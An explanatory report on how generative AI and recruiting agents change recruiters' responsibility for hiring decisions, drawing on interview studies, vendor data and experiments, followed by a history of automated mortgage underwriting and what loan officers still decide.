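The recruiter with the filter placed people in technical jobs. She had ChatGPT explain unfamiliar technologies and write her screening questions. She admitted she would know far more if someone trained her properly, and said, "I'm just reading from a prompter." If a candidate gave a wrong answer confidently, she might not be able to tell. The participant with one year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she feared she couldn't do her job if she lost access to it. When asked whether there was anything AI shouldn't do, she was sure there was but couldn't think of an example.

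Surati and colleagues count this last answer as deskilling too. They regard deciding which tasks to give to AI as a professional skill that people can lose if tools gradually enter their work.

By contrast, one senior recruiter learned from ChatGPT how to write Excel formulas and can now do a lookup by herself. The recruiter who read from a prompter also said that AI's explanations helped her talk to candidates, who would hang up if she mispronounced the name of a technology.

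The evidence for deskilling is only suggestive, because nobody tested these recruiters before and after they began using AI. The interviewers asked participants directly whether they felt they had lost any skills, and the wording, meant to draw frank answers, may have encouraged people to find something to admit. Some of the examples also show reluctance more than inability. The chief executive said that reading résumés by hand was like reading a book and that she wasn't going to do it, but she could presumably still do it if she had to. The newest recruiters never had these skills, so the danger for them is that they will be expected to supervise a kind of work they have never done.

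### Recruiters who worked around earlier tools

In studies of older software, more recruiters disputed its output. Most of those tools searched databases, ranked profiles or scored tests, so their output was easier to recognize as a recommendation than a software-written paragraph in a job description.

*Finding the Magic Sauce* is the weakest evidence on this point. Its ten recruiters, interviewed between May 2021 and May 2022, mostly worked in or around the technology industry. They wanted a human to have the "final say", filters they could adjust, and reasons for each recommendation. But they were answering questions about what recruitment tools should offer, and the interviewers prompted them with features such as automatic filtering and an avatar that conducts interviews. A few said they would check a tool's recommendations by hand to avoid losing good candidates. One thought that technology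 able to assess candidates reliably was many years away, which has since become a less convincing reason for human control.

Li and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and other HR professionals between June and September 2020. One, a technical recruiter, used LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter every day but avoided their AI features as far as she could. She wrote her own keyword searches, reordered the results and read far down the list, because some of her best hires had met only 75% or 80% of the requirements. She also refused to rate suggested candidates, for fear that her ratings would change what her colleagues saw. Over time she noticed the websites removing the manual options she depended on.

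Another recruiter in the same study had to ask highly skilled candidates to complete an automated assessment, and he was losing many of them. The system allowed him to override the requirement and ask the questions himself. He did so for one candidate, who became the best hire he ever made. His story suggests that he owned the decision, since he did extra work, went against company policy and judged the result as his own. But people tend to remember successes like this one, and they are less likely to tell researchers about overrides that ended badly.

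Recruiters seemed less likely to look beyond a score when they were hiring more people. Li and colleagues found less human involvement as the numbers rose, from an agency filling several dozen jobs to a multinational hiring thousands of people for identical call-center jobs. At a company that used the assessments to choose interns, an HR analyst said that staff rarely reviewed candidates in the bottom tier. A manager elsewhere set the cutoff himself after looking at how many people had taken the test and how their scores were spread. He used it to keep the workload manageable as well as to find good people. He also marked assessments by hand, and the system adjusted to his marks.

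Recruiters speak most explicitly of ownership in *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring* (Fernandez Cruz, 2024), which draws on interviews with 42 US recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021. All of them hired in large volumes and used AI to find candidates. They often said they were valuable to their employers because they owned this part of the process. Jessie, a technical recruiter, wondered why the software proposed people who lacked what she needed. She said that if a client disliked someone she sent, "that reflects back on me".

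Jessie's worry about her reputation with the client gave her a reason to check the people she put forward, but much less reason to look for good candidates the software had missed, because the client would never hear of them.

Correcting the software didn't always make the process fairer, either. Some recruiters guessed people's ages from their graduation dates or judged their "polish" from their photographs. Victoria, who recruited for law firms and other companies, said she wouldn't send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if the candidate's LinkedIn profile had a Black Lives Matter banner. She owned that rejection, in the ordinary sense, more fully than Tom owned any of his bulk rejections, because she saw the candidate, had a reason and overrode the recommendation.

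Six of the 42 kept strictly to the listed requirements. Some worked for managers who set tight rules, and others didn't know the employer well enough to do anything else. Tao, who worked for a staffing agency, said he "didn't know much about the firm". Recruiters like him had little of the job knowledge or permission they needed to use their own judgment. Fernandez Cruz acknowledges that interviews can't fully separate what recruiters say they do from what they do.

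### A hiring algorithm at "MultiCo"

For *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman observed hiring for graduate trainee programs at a large European company they call MultiCo. Between October 2018 and April 2019, they did 726 hours of observation, with 110 meetings and 27 selection events. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 places. Candidates played computer games designed to measure traits such as assertiveness, and an algorithm gave each candidate a match score by comparing their results with those of the company's top performers.

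The HR team had decided to keep a human in the loop. No one would receive an automatic rejection, and HR staff would review the scores at a weekly meeting. At first, though, they rejected people by a fixed threshold to treat everyone the same, so the score determined each rejection even though staff were present.

This didn't last. Some programs attracted too few applicants, so HR staff began to vary the threshold. They could demand at least 85% for a management program in Germany, where the company was popular, but had to accept lower scores for a supply program in Britain. They also made exceptions for individuals. "Can we give him a chance?" someone would ask about a candidate just below the threshold. This is good evidence that staff exercised control, because the researchers saw it happen and didn't have to rely on what staff said in interviews. The motives were mixed, because managers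 had places to fill, but the people asking at least treated the outcome as something the group could change.

The HR manager disliked the exceptions because she thought they made the process inconsistent. She asked the data scientists for better thresholds that would stay fixed for the whole recruitment cycle. She was also taking responsibility, but for the rule and its equal application, while her staff took responsibility for individual candidates. These responsibilities can conflict, as they did when the algorithm rejected a sales manager's own intern. The sales manager had seen the intern do the job well, and he was furious and demanded to know how anyone could explain the result. HR answered for the decision by defending consistency, which did not satisfy him.

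Some candidates accidentally bypassed the algorithm because recruiters started using it at different times. One of them was the only person to receive an offer from the sales program in Spain, and an HR professional pointed out at a meeting that they would have rejected him under the current rules. The data later showed that human assessors had turned down candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the AI assessment worked, and the data scientists' manager asked whether the human assessment did. One successful candidate was too little evidence to answer either question, and nobody could see how the candidates the assessors rejected would have performed.

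Van den Broek and colleagues were studying fairness and described their findings as preliminary. In a later two-year study of developers building a hiring system, *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), they found that the developers set out to exclude experts' knowledge but ended up alternating between excluding and including it. A score may therefore already contain some of the judgment it was supposed to replace, which makes it even harder to separate the tool's part in a decision from the recruiter's.

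*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) uses employment records and job applications from one of Sweden's largest food retailers to compare traditional recruitment with recruitment by algorithm. It introduces the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" to help explain how recruiting managers respond when software takes over part of the process. The company had hoped for a more diverse workforce, but diversity fell. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute this mainly to an unintended interaction between the managers and the algorithms, and less to bias in the algorithms themselves. If they are right, the managers had a large influence on the result without meaning to, and may have exercised more control than they knew, whereas Surati and colleagues suspect recruiters of claiming more control than they exercise.

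## What mass applications and recruiting agents leave for recruiters to review

A recruiter has control only over applications she has time to consider. Generative AI has made applying so easy that she may have less time for each one, and many employers have responded by having software do more of the reading.

### Cheaper applications

Tailoring a job application could easily take an hour, because the applicant had to read the advertisement, work out what the employer wanted and rewrite her cover letter to match. A chatbot now does the rewriting in seconds, so someone with ten hours a week for job hunting can send a hundred tailored applications instead of ten, although there are no more jobs than before.

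Applicants also used to rule themselves out. One person Surati and colleagues interviewed said that someone reading a posting himself might see that he wasn't eligible and give up, but people now use AI to apply anyway. SAP, which owns the recruiting platform SmartRecruiters, reports in *The recruiting AI standoff* a rise in "serial applicants", who send at least ten applications a day or 50 a month, or several within the same hour.

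AI only partly explains the rise in applications in Britain. Tyler (2026), in *The application explosion*, gives three other reasons: graduate vacancies fell by 8% in a year, candidates increasingly apply before deciding whether they want the job, and many employers have dropped academic requirements that used to put people off.

### Applications per job and per recruiter

Most counts of applications come from companies that sell hiring software, and recruiters who feel swamped are easier to sell it to. One exception is an employer survey by the Institute of Student Employers, a British membership body, which found 141 applications per graduate role and 96 per apprenticeship (ISE, 2026). Two decades ago, the average was 38 per graduate vacancy, according to Tyler.

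US figures vary widely. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026) reports 194 applications per hire, based on 161.8 million applications to the software company's US customers between January and August 2026. HR Dive (2026) reported that another vendor, Employ, counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 the year before. But BioSpectrum Jobs' *AI Is Reshaping Early Career Hiring Expectations, New ICIMS Data Reveals* gives an average of 31 applicants per open role among customers of the vendor iCIMS. According to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), a post by a company that sells résumé checks, the October workforce report from the software company Workday (2026) gave a median of 69 applicants per filled role, up from 58 a year earlier.

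These companies count different things. A few jobs with 2,000 applicants each can raise an average a lot but barely change a median. The number of applications per hire also depends on how many vacancies an employer closes without hiring anyone, and Greenhouse's customers did this with a third of their openings. The number varies with company size too, from 474 applications per hire at Greenhouse's smallest customers to 171 at its largest.

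Growth in application volume may have slowed. Greenhouse found that volume stayed flat between January and August 2026, and ISE's graduate figure was almost the same as the 140 it reported for 2025. However, Workday's median suggests that growth has not slowed.

The load on each recruiter has grown faster than the number of applications per job. Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, from another software vendor, says that recruiters handle 93% more applications and 40% more open roles than in 2021. That works out to about 38% more applications per role (1.93 / 1.40). So roughly half of the extra work comes from applicants and half from employers giving each recruiter more jobs to fill, which recruiters who blame AI-written applications for their workload may overlook.

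### Minutes per application

Recruiting Headlines' *About that Surge in Job Applications* reports figures from the vendor Ashby showing that recruiters average seven hires a quarter and receive more than 300 applications per role. If a recruiter works 40 hours a week for 13 weeks, spends a quarter of that time reading applications and makes one hire per role, she has about 130 hours to read the applications for seven roles.

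| Applications per role | Applications per quarter | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 483 | 16 minutes |
| 300 | 2,100 | 3 minutes 43 seconds |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 67 seconds |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 33 seconds |

A recruiter who receives 300 applications per role could read every one, if briefly. The claim that nobody could read every application is fair for a recruiter such as Erin Bortz of Huntress, whose jobs can attract more than 2,000 applicants, but doubtful for an average vacancy.

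The calculation spreads the reading evenly over three months, but recruiters can't do that. Bortz told IT Brew that if her team took two weeks to reply, good candidates might already have accepted other offers. Reading 2,000 applications at three minutes each takes 100 hours, and she has only 80 working hours in two weeks, with other jobs to fill. So the pressure to let software choose what to read first comes as much from the deadline as from the number of applications.

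### When a good cover letter stops meaning much

Extra minutes spent reviewing an application are useful only if it contains useful information. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how effort can signal ability. Suppose a capable programmer needs 20 minutes to write a convincing proposal for a job and a weak one needs two hours. The weak one will often not bother, so an employer can learn something about a programmer's ability from a good proposal. If both can write one in ten seconds, the employer can no longer use it to distinguish between them.

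In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off coding jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer spent on it. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. This was a large advantage, since prices in the sample ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job.

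Both relationships weakened sharply or disappeared after language models spread. Among proposals that freelancers wrote with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, the more tailored ones took less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modeling the market from the earlier data and simulating hiring with proposals that had no value as signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

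Those percentages describe an extreme case in which written applications carry no information. Hiring for a payroll job also differs from hiring for a $100 coding task because the employer usually has a work history to look at and will interview people first. On Freelancer.com, a freelancer's reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Recruiters for ordinary jobs probably have more information, so they may lose less.

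Recruiters may also rely more heavily on what they can verify. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) modeled an employer who can observe qualifications and work history but must infer everything else from material that applicants can polish. As the gap in polishing ability between equally qualified applicants grows, the best hiring rule gets closer to using only qualifications and history. Qian and Yu propose that the employer accept the applicants with the strongest records directly and give some of the others a chance to be accepted based on the rest of their application.

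This hurts applicants whose case depends on an explanation. Amira, the payroll applicant who was three weeks from getting her certificate, could prove her exam result. But when an applicant writes that she learned payroll by keeping the books for her family's shop, it is now harder to tell whether a chatbot made that up, and even a recruiter who reads carefully may have to guess.

Some recruiters guess who has used AI, and the "gut checks" that Surati and colleagues recorded may lead them to dismiss the people they suspect. Among British graduate employers, 92% told ISE in 2026 that they had suspected or confirmed misconduct by candidates, up from 78% in 2024. The most common kinds were unauthorized use of AI in interviews and online assessments. A recruiter who rejects someone on a hunch has made the decision herself, but she will rarely find out whether she was right.

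### What a recruiting agent does

Some employers now use a recruiting agent, an AI system that carries out several hiring steps by itself. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, use the term only for a system that tracks each case, uses tools to gather information and chooses its next step based on what it finds. A knockout question doesn't meet this definition because it applies the same rule every time.

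Zhao and Wei's review sorts systems by the most they are permitted to do in the workflow: observe, recommend, prepare or execute. Drafting a rejection email counts as preparing, and sending it counts as executing. The review records separately who makes the employment decision, because an agent may be free to send messages and book meetings while a person still chooses whom to hire. None of the 40 works they mapped established that a system could safely make that final decision.

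Vendors emphasize that people stay involved. Metaview (2026), for example, promised "human oversight" when it announced a two-way connection between its agents and Workday's software. How much a person can oversee depends on where the agent stops for approval and what it shows them at that point.

Suppose Tom, the payroll recruiter, uses an agent for his next vacancy. The product and the numbers are invented, and real products differ in which of these steps they cover and how often they require approval.

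| Step | What the agent does | What Tom sees and approves | What he doesn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Turns the job description into criteria and searches 3,000 profiles | The criteria and a list of 80 people | The other 2,920 profiles |
| Message | Writes to the 80 and answers their questions | One sample message | Conversations with the 52 who didn't go on to apply |
| Screen | Compares the other 28 and 400 direct applicants with the criteria | The top 40, with two lines about each | The other 388 applications |
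| Interview | Questions the 40 by phone | A summary and a score for each | What the summaries leave out |
| Schedule | Offers the top 10 a meeting with Tom | His calendar | Why two of them withdrew |
| Recommend or reject | Recommends five of the remaining eight and drafts 421 rejections | Five names and a button to send the rejections | The reasons behind most of the 421 |

Tom approves something at nearly every step, and each approval is reasonable. But checking the five finalists carefully won't bring back anyone the agent missed during the search. Zhao and Wei similarly argue that when evaluating a system, a score for the final output can hide earlier failures.

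In the search step, the agent also considered 2,920 people without their ever finding out, which hardly happened when recruiters waited for people to apply. Nobody formally rejected them, so they won't ask for an explanation and Tom will never have to give one.

An agent's reply to a seemingly routine question can end a candidacy. One of the 52 might ask whether she could work four days a week, and the agent, going by the job description, might reply that the job was full-time. Tom would have agreed to four days, but approving one sample message gave him no chance to step in before the reply ended her candidacy.

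Candidates could alert the recruiter by asking for a person. Workable (2026), which sells a recruiting agent, announced in November that 0.1% of the candidates who engaged with it had done so. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have known they could ask, or may have feared that asking would count against them.

Some of this could easily be fixed by having the agent give Tom a list of every question it answered with a "no", which he could check for mistakes. Some people wouldn't check, as shown by the recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study who could move her agent's picks forward "almost blindly".

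### Interviews led by AI

The best experimental evidence concerns the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm filling customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Zhao and Wei give the number of randomized applications as 67,056. In all three groups, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and used them, along with a standardized test, to make the hiring decisions.

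Applicants in the AI interview group received 12% more job offers than those in the human group, 18% more started work, and 17% more were still employed after 30 days. Recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would produce worse results. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI.

This is good evidence that software can conduct the interview and still leave the recruiter a real decision. The recruiters rated AI-led interviews more highly than human-led ones, yet gave the test more weight when deciding, so they evidently didn't just approve everyone who interviewed well. Perhaps recruiters trust a conversation less when they weren't part of it, which would fit Qian and Yu's prediction that employers fall back on evidence applicants can't easily polish.

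However, the AI in this experiment only collected evidence for the recruiters to evaluate, while Tom's agent also picks the people to interview, scores them and drafts the rejections. The experiment measured offers and retention, which don't show whether recruiters felt more or less responsible for people they had never spoken to.

### Nominal approval or time for careful review

Automation might reduce the recruiter to clicking "approve" on a list she had no part in making, or it might free her from hundreds of hopeless applications so that she can consider a few people properly.

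The recruiter with 2,100 applications a quarter and 130 hours to read them has under four minutes for each. If an agent forwards only one in ten, she has 210 to read and could spend 37 minutes on each. She could also keep to her old pace and finish in 13 hours, in which case her employer may well decide how she uses the other 117.

Kevin Connolly, Ashby's head of data, told Recruiting Headlines that teams now spend less time interviewing "low-signal" candidates and more time "deeply evaluating strong matches". Ashby sells recruiting software, but Gem's figures are at least consistent with his view. Interviews per hire are up by 33%, and hiring for a technical role takes about 26 hours of interviewers' time. Managers and future colleagues presumably do much of that interviewing, though, so the figures don't show that recruiters look at applications more carefully.

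Other figures suggest that employers have used the time to give recruiters more work. The teams in Gem's data are 14% smaller than in 2021, and each recruiter has 40% more open roles. Greenhouse found that monthly hires per recruiter rose 10.6% between January and August 2026. Neither company's figures isolate the effect of AI, and 2021 was an unusual year for hiring.

It's also unclear how much time the software saves. *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (IT Brief UK, April 2026) reports a CV-Library survey of British recruiters in which 83% used AI to speed up hiring but only 36% said that it did. In September, the trade outlet Human Resources Director reported that average hiring times had yet to improve (Tilo, 2026, *Average hiring time yet to improve despite AI push, report finds*). But the number of days it takes to fill a job is a poor measure of a recruiter's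 attention. A vacancy can stay open for two months because a manager is on vacation, and an agent that fills one in a week may have left the recruiter with almost nothing to do.

Both accounts may be right about different applicants. The 210 people the agent forwards to the recruiter could get more attention than anyone received before, while the other 1,890 get none. The recruiter could then truthfully say that AI had made her more careful, even though nobody had considered most of the applicants. Whether she owns those 1,890 rejections depends largely on whether she checks any of them. Reading 60 of the rejected applications for each of her seven roles would take about 26 hours a quarter at her old pace, or a little over a fifth of the time she saved.

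Employers already hold much of the data that could show whether recruiters review an agent's choices carefully or approve them as a formality. Their systems could record how long a recruiter kept each file open, whether she opened any of the rejected ones, and how many roles she was handling at the time. If approval is a formality, recruiters should spend the same time or less on each forwarded candidate after the agent is introduced, and they should handle more roles. If they use the time the agent saves for careful review, they should spend longer on each file and sometimes bring back candidates the agent rejected.

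The rate at which recruiters agree with the agent wouldn't be enough to show whether they catch its errors. An employer could plant a few errors, such as ranking a fictitious applicant near the top despite a clearly missing required license, and count how many recruiters notice. Better still, it could give the agent to a random half of its recruiters and keep everyone's number of roles the same. Any difference in how many planted errors the two groups caught would then come from the agent rather than from workload.

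## How automated underwriting changed the mortgage loan officer's job

US mortgage lenders began letting software evaluate applicants in the 1990s, long before recruiters had software agents to supervise. The industry could see which borrowers repaid, so it could check whether people or software had judged applicants better, which employers can rarely do.

Much of the evidence comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government set up to buy mortgages from lenders. They pool the loans and sell investors securities backed by them, which gives lenders money to make new loans. A lender that wants to sell them a loan has to meet their standards, so those standards shape the work of loan officers across the country.

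### Underwriting by hand

Before 1990 a mortgage application was a paper file. The loan officer met the applicant, collected documents and ordered a title search and an appraisal. According to *Jump on the bandwagon*, a trade article in National Mortgage Professional, the appraisal came back 20 to 30 days into the process. An underwriter eventually read the whole file, denied the loan or approved it, with or without stipulations, and returned the file to the loan officer. So even then, the loan officer often shared the decision with a colleague the applicant never met.

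Before automated underwriting, the rules were fairly simple, as Foote, Loewenstein and Willen explain in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (2019). Staff checked each application against set limits, such as a maximum loan as a share of the home's value. Housing costs could normally take up no more than 28% of the borrower's monthly income, and all regular debt payments no more than 36%. A single major negative often led to rejection, according to *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the credit blog Credit Slips.

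Nadia, an invented applicant, earns $5,000 a month. The mortgage she wants would cost $1,500 a month, and she pays another $400 for her car. Housing would take 30% of her income, and housing and debt together 38%, so she fails both tests. But she has saved a 25% down payment and has never missed a bill, and an underwriter might decide that these strengths made up for the ratios. Underwriters had no formula for this judgment. Programmers who tried to copy their reasoning in the early 1990s called the process "intuitive rather than scientific" (quoted by Foote and colleagues).

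An underwriter who approved Nadia's application would have owned the decision in most senses, because the underwriter would have read the file, used her own judgment and been able to explain the decision. But she would have had little chance of finding out whether her judgment was sound, because few borrowers default. Foote and colleagues point out that one underwriter was unlikely to see enough defaults to learn how different risks offset each other.

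Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac tried to make these judgments uniform with thick books of guidelines. *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009) reports that lenders interpreted the guidelines differently, so one company's A- loan could look like another's B. Two former specialists at Fair Isaac, which makes the FICO credit score, also told Poon that mortgage brokers could "cleanse" the credit reports they submitted. Fair Isaac was selling an alternative, so its former staff aren't neutral. But Poon concludes that Freddie Mac adopted the score mainly to get credit data that brokers couldn't alter.

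### From copying underwriters to predicting default

The first automated underwriting programs imitated human underwriters quickly and consistently. But by 1995 the industry seriously doubted their accuracy, because their designers had given little thought to whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound. A second approach used records of past loans to estimate which features predicted default.

Some findings about default contradicted the old underwriting rules. Credit scores, which Fair Isaac had designed for unsecured debts such as credit cards, also predicted mortgage default well. Freddie Mac found that foreclosure was more than 18 times as likely for borrowers with scores below 620 as for those with scores above 660. The share of income going to debt, which could disqualify an applicant under the old rules, predicted very little. Foote and colleagues explain that people tend to default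 when they lose income and owe more than the home is worth. Someone who loses her job can't pay the mortgage, whether it took 25% or 40% of her old salary.

In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders recommending that underwriters give a basic review to borrowers with credit scores above 660, a more comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one to those below 620. A score of 720 or more could help excuse a high debt ratio. Fannie Mae adopted the same cutoffs within a few months. Poon notes that Freddie Mac meant 660 as a soft minimum, but it quickly became the industry's dividing line between "prime" and "subprime" borrowers.

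Ann Schnare, a Freddie Mac executive, told American Banker (*Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*) that the old guidelines gave no way to trade one factor off against another or to identify when too many risks had combined. Freddie Mac put these trade-offs on a one-page form, the Gold Measure Worksheet. Each feature of a loan added or subtracted risk units, and a loan with 15 units or fewer passed. Foote and colleagues used the worksheet to score three hypothetical loans.

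| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of home value | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| Credit score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | Over 790 (−16) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Months of cash reserves | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | Fixed (0) | Fixed (0) | Adjustable (+6) |
| Total | 14: pass | 17: fail | 15: pass |

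An underwriter who followed the 28% and 36% limits would have worried most about loans A and C. On the worksheet, only loan B fails, although its borrower has modest debts. Underwriters had spent years learning to weigh a loan's strengths against its weaknesses, which could now be done by addition on a form that took minutes to complete.

### Underwriters against the worksheet

After Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 loans from a large lender, its quality-control staff reported that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Scoring 700 of them on the worksheet took a few hours. Human underwriters then took six months to re-evaluate all 1,000. Each method approved about half of the loans, but the two sets of approved loans differed substantially.

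Foote and colleagues summarize the loan results that John Straka of Freddie Mac reported in 2000. In the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those that passed, and nine times the rate of 30-day delinquency. Loans the underwriters rejected did almost exactly as well as the ones they approved. Straka concluded that the underwriters' ratings were "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

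Freddie Mac later evaluated these loans with its automated system too. The 1995 version accepted 44.8% of them, compared with 51.6% for the underwriters. The two disagreed on 48.3% of the loans, close to the figure of about 50% expected if both had chosen at random at those rates. The loans the software accepted became seriously delinquent at about a fifth of the average rate. The 2000 version accepted more than 87% of the loans, and these still performed better than the ones the underwriters accepted.

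This doesn't prove that loan officers' judgment was worthless, because the original lender had already approved every one of these loans and the reviewers were looking for bad risks that others had missed. The reviewers also worked from files, and a loan officer who had met the borrower might have known something the file left out. Straka worked on Freddie Mac's models and had an interest in the result, though that could hardly explain a gap this large.

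A randomized experiment in car lending had similar results. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied 140,000 applications that a lender had randomly assigned to human or machine underwriting. The machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human-underwritten ones, and defaults were 6.8% lower. According to the version published in 2024 under the same title, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complicated ones.

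When the mortgage systems were about to appear, American Banker's *Automation clouds future of loan originators* predicted that lenders would always need people for "story" loans, whose applicants have unusual credit histories or sources of income. Advocates of scoring likewise argued that it gave underwriters more time for files with credit problems, according to the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. But in the car-loan experiment, people did worst on files of roughly this kind, which is a problem for anyone who wants software to handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. The gap between the underwriters' results and the software's was also wider where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's, so some of them may have recognized a bad loan and approved it anyway.

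### Accept, caution or refer

By 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had each developed underwriting software that lenders could run on a desktop computer. Freddie Mac's was called Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's was called Desktop Underwriter. Staff typed in the details of the borrower and the loan. If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. If it returned "caution" or "refer", the lender had to do more screening by hand before it could sell the loan.

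*Desktop Underwriter*, a 1997 paper on Fannie Mae's system, describes two separate recommendations, one on the borrower's credit and one on whether the loan met Fannie Mae's eligibility requirements. A borrower with excellent credit could get a negative result because the loan was too large. After a positive result, the lender still had to meet conditions such as recent pay stubs, proof of the down payment and a satisfactory appraisal.

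The software spread quickly, and by 2002 about two-thirds of US mortgages went through one of these two systems or a lender's own, according to Credit Slips. A Fannie Mae executive told American Banker, in *Pushes by Fannie and Freddie Transforming Business*, that underwriting was moving to the point of sale, where staff or brokers dealt with customers. Brokers originated more than 65% of single-family loans in 2002, according to Pafenberg's *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (2004). In the subprime market, approval by a lender's system gave brokers "something more tangible" to tell a borrower, according to an opinion piece in HousingWire.

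Automated underwriting made unfavorable decisions harder to explain. Borrowers and lenders complained that the systems were black boxes, and in mid-2000 Freddie Mac disclosed that its software considered 14 factors, the most important being the borrower's equity, the type of loan and credit scores. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), Fannie Mae also lists the factors in Desktop Underwriter but doesn't publish the algorithm. Those factors include late payments, credit card use, savings and down payment size, but not race or neighborhood.

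Two changes in 2025 loosened the rules on credit scores. In July the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 as an alternative to the older FICO score that both companies had long required. In November Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans submitted through Desktop Underwriter. Loan officers used to be able to tell an applicant with a score of 610 that Fannie Mae wouldn't buy the loan, but now they have to run the application to find out.

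### Who pays when an approved loan goes bad

A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac makes promises about it, known as representations and warranties, such as that the borrower's stated income is real and that the loan meets the buyer's guidelines. If a promise is false, the buyer can require the lender to buy the loan back. Under manual underwriting, the lender also vouched for its own judgment. If a borrower approved as an exception defaulted, a reviewer could reopen the file and conclude that the down payment had never justified the exception.

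The automated systems relieved lenders of part of this burden. American Banker's *Automation to make loans cheaper and quicker*, written in the systems' early years, reports that when the two companies' software approved a loan, they bought it without recourse, so they bore the loss, not the lender, if the borrower defaulted. The lender no longer had to defend the judgment that Nadia was a good risk, but it still had to enter accurate data and meet the conditions, so an "accept" did not protect it if her pay stub was false. In 2016 Fannie Mae extended the relief to data on income, assets and employment that its system could validate electronically.

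Lenders care so much about paperwork because they can lose far more on a loan they have to buy back than they earn on a good one. Suppose a lender earns $4,000 on a $300,000 loan. The borrower soon defaults, Fannie Mae discovers that nobody verified her job, and the lender has to buy back the loan and sell the house for $230,000. It loses $70,000, the profit on about 18 loans, whereas refusing a good borrower would have cost it $4,000.

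After house prices fell in the late 2000s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac demanded that lenders buy back more incorrectly underwritten loans, and lenders began to follow the companies' policies more carefully. Foote and colleagues think this probably helped make refinancing slower. From September 2012 the companies introduced time limits on repurchase demands and gave lenders more guidance on which defects could lead to one.

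A loan officer can now truthfully say that she didn't judge Nadia to be a good risk, but she can't disclaim responsibility for a missing bank statement. It would be natural for her to take the most care over the documents, since her employer can lose money if they are wrong. Loan processing slowed after the crash, which fits this, but the slowdown reflects lenders' procedures and can't show what any loan officer felt responsible for.

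### Faster loans, and more of them

Foote and colleagues measured how long mortgages took, using confidential records of when people applied and when their loans closed. The time to refinance fell sharply between 1995 and 1998. It rose again after 2007, but when they published their paper in 2019 it was still about 10 business days shorter than before 1995. Loans for buying a home got no faster, probably because buyers and sellers choose a closing date that suits their move.

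Lenders also approved people the old rules would have kept out. A 1996 article on the promise of the technology featured Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income, but she was approved in three days.

Across the country, the link between income and mortgage size weakened during the 1990s. Homeownership rose most among young people with at least some college education, whose incomes were low but likely to grow. During the housing boom of the 2000s, average mortgages grew at every income level. Foote and colleagues attribute that boom to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising, not to looser underwriting rules.

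Poon attributes more of the growth of subprime lending to the technology. Once lenders, rating agencies and investors all used FICO scores, they could agree on how risky a borrower below 660 was, and lenders could design and sell loans for each level of risk. Both accounts can be right, since cheap and consistent scoring may have made a subprime market possible without determining how much people wanted to borrow. In that market, the person dealing with the customer had reason to focus less on whether the company should lend and more on what terms to offer.

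### What people still decide

News 12, a New York broadcaster, has reported that lending officers officially make mortgage decisions but that "in reality" software does. That is broadly true of approvals but, according to lenders' records, not of refusals.

Bhutta and colleagues examined nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 that lenders had run through one of the three main government-backed systems. The systems' recommendations weren't binding. Lenders refused about 7% of the applications that received a positive recommendation and about 60% of those that didn't. The table applies these rates to 1,000 applications.

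| Recommendation | Applications | Lender approved | Lender refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 940 | 874 | 66 |
| Not positive | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 898 | 102 |

The software had passed about two-thirds of the applicants whom lenders refused, so a lender that blamed the system for a refusal would usually be wrong.

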